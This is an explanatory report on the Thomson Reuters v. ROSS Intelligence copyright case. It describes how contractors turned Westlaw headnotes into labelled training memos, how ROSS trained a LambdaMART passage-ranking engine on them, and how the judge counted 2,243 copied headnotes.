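ROSS Intelligence's appeal brief includes an excerpt from a memo on the question "Is it necessary to establish a fiduciary relationship for a claim of accounting?" A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's interest, as a trustee does. In a claim for accounting, one person asks a court to make another disclose what he did with money or property, and usually to pay what he owes. The question is therefore whether the person making the claim must first prove that the other owed him such a duty.

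ROSS calls this a basic legal question and says that LegalEase often adapted such questions from headnotes. It does not give the headnote behind this one, if there was one. The question is more general than the one about Nevada and sounds more like something a lawyer would ask. ROSS may have chosen it for that reason, and Thomson Reuters had its own reasons for choosing the Nevada example.

The memo listed four to six direct quotations from opinions below the question. By ROSS's figures, the average memo was about two pages long. The drafter gave each quotation one of four labels, which Montgomery-Reeves defines by how responsive the quotation is to the question. The quotations in the right-hand column of this table are invented examples of how the labels might apply to the question about accounting.

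| Label | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Completely responsive | A court holds that a claimant must prove a fiduciary relationship to obtain an accounting |
| Good | Mostly responsive | A court remarks that claims for accounting usually arise between fiduciaries |
| Topical | Somewhat responsive | A court explains what an accounting is |
| Irrelevant | Not responsive | A court rules on the deadline for an appeal |

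Great and irrelevant are easy to tell apart, but the labels between them take more judgment. Two lawyers might disagree about whether the remark in the second row is good or only topical, since it describes what usually happens and leaves open whether the relationship is necessary. ROSS Intelligence stresses this judgment, saying that the ranking of the answers reflected the LegalEase lawyer's own opinion.

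The Third Circuit and ROSS describe the required mix of labels differently. According to Montgomery-Reeves, each memo needed at least one passage with each of the four labels. ROSS says each memo had up to four passages labelled great or good, one labelled topical and one labelled irrelevant.

A memo with one great, one good, one topical and one irrelevant passage fits both descriptions. A memo with two great passages, one topical and one irrelevant fits only ROSS's, because the court's requires a good passage. The court's description also covers a memo with one great, one good, two topical and two irrelevant passages, which ROSS's does not. Perhaps the court was describing the instructions and ROSS was describing the usual result. ROSS cites its expert's report for its version.

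The difference affects the balance of good and weak passages in the training data. If ROSS is right, every memo had exactly two weak passages, and between half and two-thirds of all passages were great or good. Under the court's description, as few as a third of the passages in a six-passage memo could be great or good.

### Where the "great" passages came from

According to Montgomery-Reeves's opinion for the Third Circuit, the great passages that drafters used as answers were "most frequently" the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question.

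A drafter who had reworded the Nevada headnote could click through to the linked paragraph about inferring abandonment, copy it into the memo and label it "great". The drafter did not have to read the rest of the opinion or search other opinions for a better answer.

The question in such a memo came from a Westlaw editor's decision that the point about abandonment deserved a headnote, and the best answer came from the paragraph the editor had picked to support it. The drafter kept the two together and added a label. Thomson Reuters cites testimony in which, it says, ROSS's contractors admitted copying linked passages in this way.

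This is why Thomson Reuters objects to comparing only the wording of headnotes and questions. In its 2024 filing, it argued that the "selection and arrangement" of headnotes with matching passages was an integral part of its copyright, and that these choices were what made the headnotes valuable to ROSS. Even when a headnote quotes a judge word for word, an editor has decided which passage best supports the point. On this view, a drafter who thoroughly reworded the headnote but kept the linked passage would still have taken the editor's choice of passage from Westlaw.

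However, choosing which passage to link to a headnote may involve little creativity. Once an editor has written a headnote about a point in an opinion, the passage to link to is usually the one where the judge makes that point, and most lawyers would pick the same paragraph. Bibas took roughly this view in a 2023 ruling. He wrote that editors' choices about what to summarize and where to attach a headnote were "constrained", and that the heart of a headnote was its original expression, not its link. He replaced that ruling's analysis of fair use in 2025.

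The objection is weaker when an opinion makes the same point in several places, or when a headnote draws on a long passage. It also does not affect the practical value of the links, since a link can save a drafter a lot of work even if making it took little imagination.

The court's phrase "most frequently" could mean slightly more than half of the great passages or nearly all of them, and Montgomery-Reeves uses it only about great passages. If each memo had one passage that a Westlaw editor had linked to the headnote, that passage would make up a quarter of a four-passage memo and a sixth of a six-passage one. Drafters had to find the rest another way. The list of cases under the same key number was an obvious place to look for good and topical passages, since those cases deal with the same point, while an irrelevant passage could come from almost anywhere.

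ROSS's claim that the answers reflected a LegalEase lawyer's opinion is probably fair for much of each memo. It is least convincing for the "great" passages, because a drafter who accepted an editor's link gave an opinion only by agreeing with the editor.

### Who did the work?

Public documents do not show which parts of the work Morae Global did and which LegalEase did. In October 2021, seventeen months after suing ROSS, Thomson Reuters gave notice that it would subpoena Morae. The notice also covered a business called Clutch Group. Thomson Reuters asked for Morae's contracts with LegalEase, any request that Morae use Westlaw, and records of how Morae had used Westlaw content to create memos. It also asked who had decided the memos' format and structure, and how.

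By 2023, neither side distinguished between the two contractors' conduct, so Bibas referred only to LegalEase. Montgomery-Reeves writes that drafters for both companies used thousands of headnotes to create the questions. She does not say how many memos each company produced.

Who wrote the guides matters more, because it bears on how much ROSS controlled. In 2025 Bibas wrote that LegalEase gave the drafters their guide. The perpetuities example also points to LegalEase, because "we would prepare 42 memos" sounds like a contractor planning its own work. Its author could still have been following instructions from ROSS. According to Bibas, Thomson Reuters had testimony that ROSS dictated LegalEase's practices, while ROSS had evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted micromanagement. He left the dispute to a jury.

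### Automated downloading

For a time, LegalEase used a text-scraping bot, a program that opens web pages and saves their text automatically, to help produce the memos. Bibas mentioned the bot among the basic, undisputed facts in his 2023 ruling but did not explain which steps it carried out. It could have collected headnotes and their linked passages together, since both appear on the same Westlaw page, but a person may still have written the questions and assigned the labels.

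A bot would have helped LegalEase work faster. If LegalEase had to finish the memos between mid-2017, when its Westlaw use rose, and January 2018, when its subscription ended, it needed to produce nearly 4,000 a month.

Thomson Reuters says in its appeal brief that the contractors copied about 17,000 annotated cases to obtain the headnotes used in the memos, and hundreds of thousands over the whole project. An annotated case is an opinion plus everything Westlaw's editors have added to it.

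Thomson Reuters's numbers are so large partly because of how it counts. In its 2024 filing, it argued that each time LegalEase opened a case on Westlaw to take one headnote, LegalEase copied the entire annotated case, including all the other headnotes and the synopsis at the top. The opinion in the Nevada example had at least 13 headnotes, so by this reasoning a drafter who wanted only the one about abandonment would have copied all of them.

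The 17,000 cases are therefore what LegalEase took from Westlaw, not what it passed on to ROSS. With 25,000 memos, that is about three memos for every two cases, which is plausible because drafters could take several headnotes from the same opinion.

The larger figure is harder to interpret. The memos contained at least 100,000 passages, and drafters presumably looked at many opinions they didn't quote, so they could have opened hundreds of thousands of cases without copying a single headnote. LegalEase's heavy use of Westlaw makes the total believable, but it doesn't show how much of that use was copying rather than reading. Bibas made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that one might expect a legal research project to use Westlaw, and that "merely using the service is not infringement".

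The bot raises a separate problem because LegalEase had agreed to limits on how it used Westlaw. Under the standard terms Thomson Reuters quotes in its complaint, a subscriber may not "copy, download, scrape" or store Westlaw content except as the agreement allows. Bibas quotes two more terms, one banning running software on West's products or network and one banning password sharing. Thomson Reuters alleges that LegalEase broke both and that ROSS induced it to do so.

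Thomson Reuters said the bot and the shared passwords also cost it money, because without them LegalEase would have had to buy more subscriptions or keep its subscriptions longer. In 2023, Bibas accepted that Thomson Reuters had shown this harm, which he treated as separate from any harm caused by copying. But he found it "far less clear" that ROSS knew about the bot or the passwords than that it knew LegalEase was using Westlaw. He left a jury to decide whether ROSS was responsible for the bot and the passwords.

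### The topic list and the annotated opinions

LegalEase also sent ROSS two sets of Westlaw material outside the memos: the list of 91 Key Number topics and the 500 annotated opinions.

According to Bibas, ROSS's abandoned experiment with its own list of 38 topics was called the Classifier Project. The name suggests that ROSS wanted a program to sort legal text by subject, which is a different task from ranking answers to a question. ROSS's admission that it considered Westlaw's 91 topics therefore does not show that it used them in its search engine. This reasoning does not cover the topic labels in the memos' file names, which came with material that ROSS did use for training.

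The 500 opinions were a small fraction of the annotated cases that LegalEase allegedly copied, but unlike the rest, they reached ROSS with the editors' additions still attached. They contained the headnotes in Westlaw's wording, with their key numbers, whereas a memo normally contained a reworded headnote and quotations from judges. Thomson Reuters also asked Morae for every decision with headnotes that Morae had supplied to LegalEase for the ROSS project, according to the subpoena notice.

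In 2025 Bibas declined to rule on these opinions because the parties still disputed how and how much ROSS had accessed them. He also left open whether and how ROSS had used the Key Number System. He found infringement only of headnotes that drafters had turned into memo questions.

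## How did ROSS turn the memos into a search engine?

ROSS converted the memos into numbers, which it used to train a program that ranks passages. Montgomery-Reeves covers this stage in one sentence of the Third Circuit's opinion. Most of the detail comes from ROSS's appeal brief, which cites expert evidence for the main steps, and some comes from a guide that ROSS wrote for customers. In 2023, Bibas noted that the companies still disputed how ROSS's AI worked. By 2025, he treated it as settled that the AI did not write new text or show users any headnotes.

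### Preparing the text

ROSS Intelligence says it first removed "stop words", very common words such as "is", "to" and "of", because they disrupt computational analysis. It calls this step tokenizing, although programmers normally use that term for splitting text into words. It then reduced each remaining word to its dictionary form, so that "swam", "swum" and "swimming" all became "swim".

This makes it easier to match a question with a passage. The memo question about accounting would shrink to roughly "necessary establish fiduciary relationship claim accounting". Suppose an opinion contains the words "such claims fail unless the plaintiff has established that fiduciary relationships existed". Only one of the six words in the shortened question, "fiduciary", appears there in the same form. After the program reduces the opinion's words too, four of the six match.

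The clean-up can lose some of a sentence's meaning. "The landlord is sued by the tenant" and "the landlord sued the tenant" both become "the landlord sue the tenant", although they describe opposite lawsuits. In its brief, ROSS illustrates that its engine could tell who did what to whom with "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which still differ in word order after the clean-up. But judges often write in the passive, and the engine could tell passive sentences from active ones like those about the landlord only if ROSS analysed the grammar before removing the small words. ROSS does not say in its brief whether it did.

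### Twenty-seven numbers for each passage

ROSS then calculated 27 features for each question and passage. A feature is a number that describes the question, the passage or the relation between them. According to Bibas, ROSS called the program that did the calculations the "Featurizer".

In its brief, ROSS Intelligence does not list the 27 features, but it contrasts a simple signal, such as a keyword match, with a complex one that reflects the relationship between words. It also says the numbers reflected grammar, meaning and context.

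ROSS Intelligence's *A Visual Guide to AI*, an undated introduction for customers, describes word embeddings as one of the key features. A word embedding gives each word a position in a space with many dimensions, so that words with related meanings lie close together. In ROSS's example, a lawyer who types "duty" may get a passage that mentions "negligence" but not "duty". Other features dealt with grammar, for instance by treating "gross negligence" as one phrase. ROSS also says it matched the facts and procedural stage of a case. The guide may describe a later version of the engine than the brief does, so these features may not have been among the 27.

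A feature that describes only the question, such as its length, has the same value for every passage in a memo, so by itself it can't rank one passage above another. It can still help a model that combines features, because the model might learn to rely on keyword matches for short questions and on other features for long ones.

After this step, a memo with five passages had become a table with five rows, each holding 27 numbers and a label. The 100,000 to 150,000 passages that ROSS bought would have produced about 2.7 to 4 million numbers, few enough for an ordinary laptop to handle.

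### Scoring a ranked list

ROSS used these rows to train LambdaMART, a ranking method developed at Microsoft. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes the full method and reports that a combination of LambdaMART models won one track of Yahoo's 2010 ranking contest. LambdaMART is still in use, and the default ranking objective in XGBoost, a machine-learning library, is based on it.

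To train a ranking model, a programmer needs a way to score a ranked list. A common choice is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It gives each result credit for its relevance, reduces the credit for results further down the list, and compares the total with the best total possible:

DCG = the sum, over all results, of (2^label − 1) / log2(rank + 1)

NDCG = DCG / the highest DCG possible for that question

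The numerator of the first formula is the gain. If great, good, topical and irrelevant passages are labeled 3, 2, 1 and 0, their gains are 7, 3, 1 and 0, so one great passage is worth more than two good ones. The discount, 1/log2(rank + 1), is 1 for the top result and falls to about 0.39 for the fifth. An NDCG of 1 means the passages are in the best possible order.

Here is an invented example. A memo has one great passage, two good ones, one topical and one irrelevant, and an untrained model puts them in this order:

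| Rank | Passage | Gain | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topical | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Great | 7 | 0.63 | 4.42 |
| 3 | Good | 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Irrelevant | 0 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Good | 3 | 0.39 | 1.16 |

The total is 8.08. The best order (great, good, good, topical, irrelevant) would total 10.82, so the NDCG is 8.08/10.82, or about 0.75. Swapping the top two passages raises it to about 0.95, while swapping the bottom two raises it by only 0.01. Each swap corrects one misordered pair, but a lawyer is much more likely to notice a mistake at the top of the list.

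It is not known whether ROSS used NDCG, because Burges explains that LambdaMART can work with other measures, and ROSS does not name one in its account of the training. NDCG would have been a natural choice because it can use all four labels. Some of the alternatives only separate relevant results from irrelevant ones, so using one of them would have discarded much of the grading ROSS had paid for.

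ROSS Intelligence writes that its system assigned a label of "0-3 for great, good, topical, or irrelevant". Read literally, great is 0 and irrelevant is 3, the reverse of what the NDCG formula needs. A model trained that way would learn to put irrelevant passages first. In the example above, the correct order would score 0.52, while the reverse order would score 1, the maximum.

The brief lists the numbers in ascending order and the labels from best to worst, but the two lists most likely aren't meant to match item by item. ROSS could instead have stored the labels in that order and reversed them before training. The brief cites an expert report for the labels but does not quote the report's numbering.

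### How LambdaMART learns

Training normally works by making small changes to a model and keeping those that improve its performance. This doesn't work directly with NDCG. Burges, Ragno and Le explain in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* that measures like NDCG depend only on the order that a model's scores produce. If the second-place passage's score rises slightly, NDCG stays the same unless the passage overtakes the one above it, in which case NDCG jumps. Until the order changes, NDCG doesn't show whether training is moving the model in the right direction.

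An earlier method, RankNet, avoided this problem by comparing two passages that answered the same question but had different labels. It raised the score of the better passage and lowered the score of the worse one. The change was large if the model had the pair in the wrong order and small if the better passage was already well ahead. But RankNet gave a mistake at the bottom of the list about as much weight as a mistake at the top.

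Burges and his colleagues fixed this in LambdaRank by multiplying each push by the amount that NDCG would change if the two passages swapped places. In a simplified form that leaves out a scaling constant, the formula is:

push = change in NDCG / (1 + e^(score of better passage − score of worse passage))

In the invented example, suppose the model gave the five passages scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The great passage is 0.5 behind the topical one above it, and swapping them would change NDCG by 0.205. The push on that pair is therefore 0.205/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.13. The second good passage is also 0.5 behind the irrelevant one, but swapping them would change NDCG by only 0.012, so the push is less than 0.01.

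The list has nine pairs with different labels. Adding up the pushes from all nine gives each passage a net push:

| Passage | Current score | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| Topical | 2.0 | −0.29 |
| Great | 1.5 | +0.20 |
| First good | 1.0 | +0.06 |
| Irrelevant | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Second good | 0.0 | +0.09 |

The model needs a rule that also works for new passages, and adding these numbers directly to the scores would only adjust these five. The "MART" part of LambdaMART builds that rule from regression trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features that ends in a number.

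To build a tree, the program tries every possible cut-off for each feature and picks the split that best separates passages with upward pushes from those with downward ones. Suppose one feature measures how closely a passage's grammar matches the question's, and it is high for the great passage and both good ones but low for the other two. A tree that splits on this feature would separate the three passages that should rise from the two that should fall.

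The program then works out how far to move the scores on each side, but moves them only a fraction of that distance so that a few examples don't change them too much. If the fraction is a tenth, the great passage rises from 1.50 to 1.71 and the topical one falls from 2.00 to 1.73. A second tree like the first would rank the great passage above the topical one. After each tree, the program recalculates the pushes and fits the next tree to the remaining errors. A passage's final score is the sum of its scores from all the trees.

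Burges points out that each tree in LambdaMART uses the whole training set, so the algorithm can rank results worse for some questions if the overall result improves. A few badly labelled memos would therefore have done little harm. But the same property gives repeated questions more influence. If the drafters really wrote 293 memos on the general nature of forgery, and ROSS kept them all, that point of law would have affected the ranking far more than a point with a single memo.

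ROSS built the trees from only some of the memos. According to Bibas, ROSS's lawyer told the court that ROSS had discarded some memos, but also confirmed twice that it used 80% for initial training and 20% for later validation, or about 20,000 and 5,000 memos. Developers use validation data to test a model on questions it has not trained on, and often to choose settings such as the number of trees. ROSS's account of the training includes neither these settings nor any validation results.

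In its customer guide, ROSS Intelligence claims to have trained the engine on over one million examples of questions and answers developed by lawyers. The memos can't account for that many, since they contained at most 150,000 answers, and even counting every pair of passages with different labels would give no more than about 325,000 examples. ROSS may have had other training data, or it may have exaggerated the number.

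### From a lawyer's question to a ranked list

ROSS Intelligence says that when a lawyer used the finished engine, a keyword search first fetched passages from the company's collection of opinions, and its AI then picked out the best ones and ranked them. This took milliseconds.

ROSS used the keyword search mainly for speed. Even at 20 passages each, ten million opinions contain 200 million passages, and calculating 27 features for every passage would have kept the lawyer waiting. A keyword search can use an index prepared in advance, like the index of a book. The slower model then has to compare only the most promising passages.

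However, the model can only reorder the opinions that the keyword search finds. If the search misses an opinion because the judge wrote "lessee" instead of "tenant", the model never scores it.

ROSS describes a more elaborate first stage in its guide. Given the example question "What is the standard for gross negligence in New York after 2004?", the engine recognized the place and date and searched only decisions after 2004 from New York's state and federal courts, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and the US Supreme Court. It then combined standard search functions with ROSS's own methods, including an analysis of which cases cite each other, which could find an important case that a keyword search had missed. This would have reduced the problem with "lessee", though the brief mentions only keyword search.

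Choosing the right passage was also harder in a live search than in the memos. Every passage in a live search had already matched some of the lawyer's keywords, so many looked relevant, whereas the irrelevant passage in a memo could be about something else entirely. The memos' topical passages were therefore probably more useful than the irrelevant ones for training the model for live searches.

ROSS Intelligence says that the engine became more accurate as it received more questions, and that the original training data would have become less important over time. But LambdaMART improves only if someone collects new evidence of which passages were better, for example from the results that lawyers opened, and trains the model again. Burges's method allows for this, since it can learn from preferences between two results without any labels. ROSS does not say in its brief whether or how often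 it retrained the engine.

### Did the engine capture meaning?

ROSS says in its brief that its model "captured meaning", that the company used neural language models to understand legal questions, and that it taught a computer to think like a lawyer.

LambdaMART can't have done much of this by itself. Its trees only compare numbers with cut-offs and don't process the text, so two passages with the same 27 numbers get the same score even if their text differs. LambdaMART also isn't a neural network, although ROSS's brief has two pages on how neural networks learn.

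Any understanding of language had to come from the features, so ROSS most likely used the "neural language models" to produce some of the 27 numbers. ROSS's guide lists embeddings as a key feature, and programmers commonly create word embeddings with neural networks. If so, a neural network measured how close two texts were in meaning, and LambdaMART set the weight of that measurement relative to keyword matches, grammar and the other features. ROSS's brief does not name the neural models or explain where they fit in.

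Unlike a keyword search, an engine of this kind could connect "duty" with "negligence", or prefer a passage in which the tenant sues the landlord over one in which the landlord sues the tenant. It did not need to work out the correct legal answer. For the question about accounting, a passage stating that a claimant must prove a fiduciary relationship and one stating that a claimant need not are both excellent results, and the lawyer has to decide which is good law.

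The memos may not have been ideal for teaching the engine to look beyond keywords. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language in headnotes, drafters often turned a headnote into a question with only light rewording, and the "great" passage was usually the one linked to that headnote. The question and its best answer would share many words because the question was derived from the answer. A model trained on such memos would learn that matching words are a strong sign of a good answer, which is less true when a lawyer types a question from scratch.

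This problem was smaller when an editor had reworded the court's point, because the question then differed in wording from the passage and the model had to connect them by other features. If this is right, the headnotes that departed furthest from the opinions were the most useful to ROSS. They included the 2,243 on which Bibas ruled against ROSS, since he chose headnotes that closely matched the memo question but not the opinion.

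In *Brief of Amici Curiae Randy Goebel and Larry Ullman*, filed in support of ROSS, Goebel and Ullman (2025) go further than ROSS does. Goebel, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, and Ullman, a technical writer, argue that ROSS generated an expert "brain" that stores case history in a meaningful way, and that this is fundamentally the same use of technology as in ChatGPT. They also say that the engine first worked out what the user was really asking, then looked for cases on that topic, whether or not they used the user's words.

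Goebel and Ullman's account doesn't fit well with ROSS's own. ROSS says the opinions stayed in a searchable collection and LambdaMART learned to rank passages from it, so the model did not store case history. The keyword search also came before the AI, not after it. Goebel and Ullman cite ROSS's brief for how the engine worked, but that page describes the AI as "re-ranking" passages. They are right that a search engine like ROSS's can do more than match keywords, and that there are many more kinds of AI than generative and non-generative. But ranking existing passages is a much narrower task than composing text as ChatGPT does.

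### What was left of the memos' wording?

ROSS Intelligence also says that the trained model contains none of the memos' wording, and it quotes expert evidence for this in its brief.

This is very plausible for LambdaMART. A trained model consists of trees of tests, each test with a feature and a cut-off, and a number at each end point of the trees. ROSS hasn't published the size of its model, but if it had 1,000 trees with ten end points each, it would contain about 28,000 numbers, fewer than one for each of the 50,000 pages of memos. Nobody could recover the Nevada question about abandoned property from those numbers.

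Bibas recorded Thomson Reuters's argument that ROSS had merely translated the headnotes into numerical data. A translation normally keeps the content of the original, so that someone could translate it back. According to Bibas, ROSS first encoded the written language as numbers and then ran those through the Featurizer. "Translation" may describe the encoding, which could have been reversed if each word had its own number. It doesn't describe the 27 features, because countless different questions and passages could produce the same values.

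The word embeddings are harder to assess because ROSS Intelligence says in its guide only that it trained the engine on legal documents. A set of embeddings includes a list of words and their positions, which depend on the training texts. If those texts included the memos, the embeddings would slightly reflect which words tended to appear together in the memos, but they would not contain any sentences from them.

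The model kept a general pattern, which Bibas describes as numerical data about the relationships among legal words. Its trees recorded which features the better passages tended to have, and for many memos the best passage was one that a Westlaw editor had chosen. In that sense, the model learned something from the editors' judgment. It did not record which passage belonged to which headnote, and it could not have written a headnote.

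Thomson Reuters calls ROSS's claim vague, but its main reply is that ROSS admits copying the memos, with the Westlaw content in them, multiple times to train its platform. In 2023, Bibas listed copies that ROSS did not contest. ROSS stored the memos on its servers, copied their content into a machine-learning "portal", sent another copy to a different server and made more on employees' computers. It then copied parts of the memos into another document while processing and labelling them.

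Both companies can be right, because ROSS is describing the finished model and Thomson Reuters is describing the files ROSS used to make it. Those files contained the memo questions in full. One of the main legal questions in the case was whether copies made during training count against a company that never shows them to anyone.

### How the engine changed

Public sources give more detail about what ROSS's search engine offered users than about how it worked. According to LawNext (2019), ROSS's first US prototype covered only bankruptcy cases. The company then added other areas of law, but users had to choose one before they could enter a question. In mid-2018 it launched a "new ROSS" that covered all federal and state courts and all practice areas, and users no longer had to choose an area first.

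The date is consistent with ROSS having trained the new engine on the memos. LegalEase lost its Westlaw subscription in January 2018, so if it had finished the memos by then, ROSS would have had about half a year to train a model on them. A broad set of questions would also have been more useful for an engine that covered every area of law. But LawNext does not mention the memos, and the new ROSS may have depended at least as much on a larger collection of opinions.

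ROSS was also involved in research on more advanced methods. Mitacs' *Methods for efficient and effective multi-document reading comprehension in the legal domain* describes one project on programs that read several documents to answer a question, and another on personalized recommendations for lawyers. The descriptions are undated and don't show whether either project led to anything customers could use.

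In August 2020, three months after Thomson Reuters sued, ROSS released a Chrome browser extension. Users could highlight text on a web page, in an email or in a PDF and search for related legal authority, Ambrogi writes in *ROSS Intelligence*, a collection of his blog posts about the company. This gave the engine a new kind of query, since a sentence highlighted in a contract or an opponent's brief is usually a statement, not a question.

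ROSS also partnered with OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. ROSS Intelligence's appeal brief includes only the title and date of an announcement, "ROSS partners with OpenAI for the launch of its API", from 11 June 2020. An API lets one company's software use another's, so ROSS may have planned to add OpenAI's language models to its product. The brief does not show whether ROSS built anything with them. The courts ruled only on the engine that returned existing passages.

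Thomson Reuters filed its lawsuit on 6 May 2020, five weeks before the partnership was announced. ROSS lists the partnership among the successes that Thomson Reuters noticed before deciding to sue, but that could be true only if Thomson Reuters had heard about it in advance.

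## How much Westlaw text was in the training data?

In his 2025 ruling, Bibas found that no reasonable jury could deny that the memo questions copied 2,243 headnotes. The real number is almost certainly much higher, because he examined only one batch of headnotes and counted only those whose wording proved the copying. Thomson Reuters accuses ROSS of copying 21,787 headnotes, and ROSS itself counts 25,000, one for each memo, when it argues that it used only a tiny part of Westlaw.

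### Why the comparison needs three texts

Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language, so a drafter who worked only from the opinion could write a memo question that matches the headnote. Checking for copying therefore requires comparing the question with both the headnote and the opinion. If the question and the headnote share wording that the opinion lacks, the drafter very probably got it from Westlaw. If all three share the wording, the comparison can't show which text the drafter used.

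The method therefore misses a lot of copying. If a drafter followed the practice guides and turned a headnote that quoted the judge exactly into a question, the wording would not reveal that the question came from the headnote.

LegalEase admitted copying at least portions of headnotes directly, according to Thomson Reuters's summary of the 2023 ruling. But that general admission doesn't identify which headnotes were copied, or show whether the words a drafter took from each one were written by the editor or the judge.

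More than four years into the lawsuit, Bibas still had no side-by-side comparison of the three texts. *Flattened fair-use factors fall flat with US judge at hearing* (Ritti, 2024) reports that he seemed surprised by this at a hearing in December 2024. Lawyers for both companies agreed to provide a comparison. ROSS's lawyer, Warrington Parker, accepted that the number of infringed headnotes would matter if the case reached a trial on damages. "Right now, they're asking us to disgorge everything," he said.

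### The "cause of action" headnote

Thomson Reuters used the same example in its 2024 filing and its appeal brief, a headnote from the Virginia case *Seymour v. Richardson*. It is the headnote on the difference between a "cause of action" and a "right of action", and it consists of one sentence of 43 words. This table sets its main parts beside the court's passage, as Thomson Reuters quoted both in 2024:

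| Headnote | Court's passage |
|---|---|
| "accrues to a person when that person first comes to a right" | "accrue to any person when that person first comes to a right" |
| "consists of act or omission constituting violation of duty" | Nothing similar in the part quoted |
| "differs from a 'right of action'" | "an obvious distinction between a cause of action and a right" |
| "the right to bring suit" | No definition of a right of action in the part quoted |

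Seventeen of the headnote's first nineteen words come from the court's sentence, in the same order. The editor shortened "is said to accrue" to "accrues", changed "any" to "a" and dropped one "an".

The rest is further from the court's language. The court distinguishes a cause of action from a right of action, but the editor reworded the distinction and added a short definition of each term. The editor also left out the details of the earlier cases, such as the sixty-day notice rule.

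However, Thomson Reuters's 2024 filing shows only part of the paragraph. The court may have mentioned an "act or omission" in a sentence the company left out, and the second row of the table would then look much more like the first. Judge Bove said at the appeal hearing that the editor had picked out three sentences and condensed them, which would fit that explanation.

Neither filing shows a memo question based on this headnote. To complete the comparison, here are three invented questions that a drafter might have written:

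| Invented question | Closest text | What the wording shows |
|---|---|---|
| When does a cause of action accrue to a person? | Headnote and opinion equally | Nothing either way |
| Does a cause of action consist of an act or omission constituting violation of duty? | Headnote | Strong evidence of copying, unless the rest of the paragraph has the same words |
| Does the sixty-day notice period run from the date of the injury? | Opinion | The drafter probably read the opinion |

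Bibas could have counted the second question but not the first, even if the same drafter had written both from the same headnote. The result depends partly on which half of the headnote the drafter happened to use.

### What ROSS's expert found

ROSS hired an expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, to compare the memo questions, the headnotes and the opinions. According to Thomson Reuters, ROSS hoped to argue that the headnotes were verbatim copies of the opinions or that the questions differed from the headnotes. For 3,384 questions, she found that the question matched the headnote but the headnote did not match the opinion.

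Thomson Reuters calls these questions "identical" to headnotes in one part of its brief and "identical or nearly-identical" in another. Bibas describes Frederiksen-Cross's finding more cautiously, saying that the questions closely resembled the headnotes, which differed significantly from the opinions. His wording is safer because turning a headnote into a question changes at least its form. He does not explain where she drew the line between a close match and a loose one.

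Frederiksen-Cross was ROSS's expert, but her work ended up helping Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters had objected that her reply report raised new arguments, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware ruled that admitting her opinions did not prejudice the company. In December 2024, a few days after the hearing, Moore (2024), a lawyer for ROSS, wrote to Judge Bibas. He said both sides agreed that Bibas should compare the texts himself, using tables by Frederiksen-Cross and by Thomson Reuters's expert, Jonathan Krein. But he asked Bibas to ignore both experts' opinions on whether the drafters had copied, citing cases in which courts had rejected expert testimony about short works.

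Bibas treated the report by ROSS's own expert as a concession that the drafters had copied the headnotes in a batch of 2,830. He then checked the batch himself.

That batch is smaller than 3,384 because the companies disagreed about 554 of the headnotes. Thomson Reuters says at least 2,830 date from after 1927, which it gives as the relevant date for the copyright term. Bibas says the disagreement was about whether valid registrations still cover the 554. On either account, the 554 were excluded because of doubts about their copyright, not because they matched the questions less closely.

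ROSS also objected to 1,623 of the 2,830, because Thomson Reuters had left them out when Bibas ordered it to list the headnotes it was suing over. Bibas accepted the objection in 2023 but changed his mind in 2025, because Thomson Reuters had filed its list on the same day that ROSS filed Frederiksen-Cross's report, and so could not have used her findings to compile it. Excluding the 1,623 would have left only 1,207 headnotes in the batch.

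### The judge's one-by-one review

Bibas made two decisions about each headnote, starting with whether the drafter had used it. Both sides agreed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw and used it to make the memos, so a question that looked more like the headnote than the opinion was strong circumstantial evidence.

The judge then decided whether the question took enough of the headnote's own expression for an ordinary user to find the two substantially similar. He wrote that he was an ordinary user of headnotes because he was a lawyer and judge. He required a closer match for headnotes with less copyrightable expression.

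In practice, a headnote passed both tests if its language very closely tracked the memo question but not the opinion. Bibas found 2,243 such headnotes. Since ROSS used practically all the memos to train or validate its engine, the copied questions reached the training data.

The other 587 headnotes in the batch of 2,830, about one in five, remain undecided. Bibas could rule for either side only where no reasonable jury would disagree. He did not clear ROSS of copying any of the headnotes, because he was not confident that a jury would have to reject infringement for any of them. ROSS's expert had placed the undecided headnotes in the same category as the rest of the batch, so her classification alone would have overstated what Thomson Reuters could prove without a trial.

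It is unclear which headnotes Bibas counted. He writes that he looked at all 3,384 and applied both tests to them, but also that he "slogged through all 2,830". He made his ruling conditional on a jury's findings about which copyrights are still valid, which suggests that the 2,243 may include some of the disputed 554. Montgomery-Reeves describes the 2,243 as coming from the 2,830. If so, Bibas accepted 79% of the headnotes he read; if they came from the 3,384, he accepted 66%. The list is in a sealed appendix, so the public can't check this or find out whether the *Seymour* headnote is on it.

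The appeal did not test the number. ROSS did not contest the copying, and Montgomery-Reeves reports the 2,243 without recounting them.

ROSS continued to describe headnotes in general as "verbatim or close-to-verbatim quotes" from opinions. Thomson Reuters complains that ROSS's appeal brief never mentions that ROSS's own expert found otherwise for this batch. The complaint is fair, but ROSS's description may be accurate for many other headnotes. Bibas ruled only on headnotes that differed from the opinions, so the 2,243 are weak evidence of how closely a typical headnote follows the opinion.

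### The 5,367 headnotes that ROSS left off its list

Thomson Reuters also asked for a ruling on a second batch of headnotes. These 5,367 headnotes were missing from the list of verbatim and near-verbatim quotations that Bibas had ordered ROSS to provide in July 2024.

Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS had put far too many headnotes on the list. ROSS had coloured words red to show that they appeared in both texts. Thomson Reuters said it did so even when the words came from different sentences or appeared in a different order. In one headnote, ROSS had marked "on a motion to dismiss", a phrase that appears nowhere in the corresponding passage. In another, it had matched the word "required", although the headnote was about what bribery statutes required and the opinion was about what a jury was required to do.

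If these examples are typical, ROSS measured shared vocabulary rather than shared wording. Two texts on the same point of law always share a lot of vocabulary. But Thomson Reuters chose the examples, so they may not be typical, and its objections to the individual entries are sealed.

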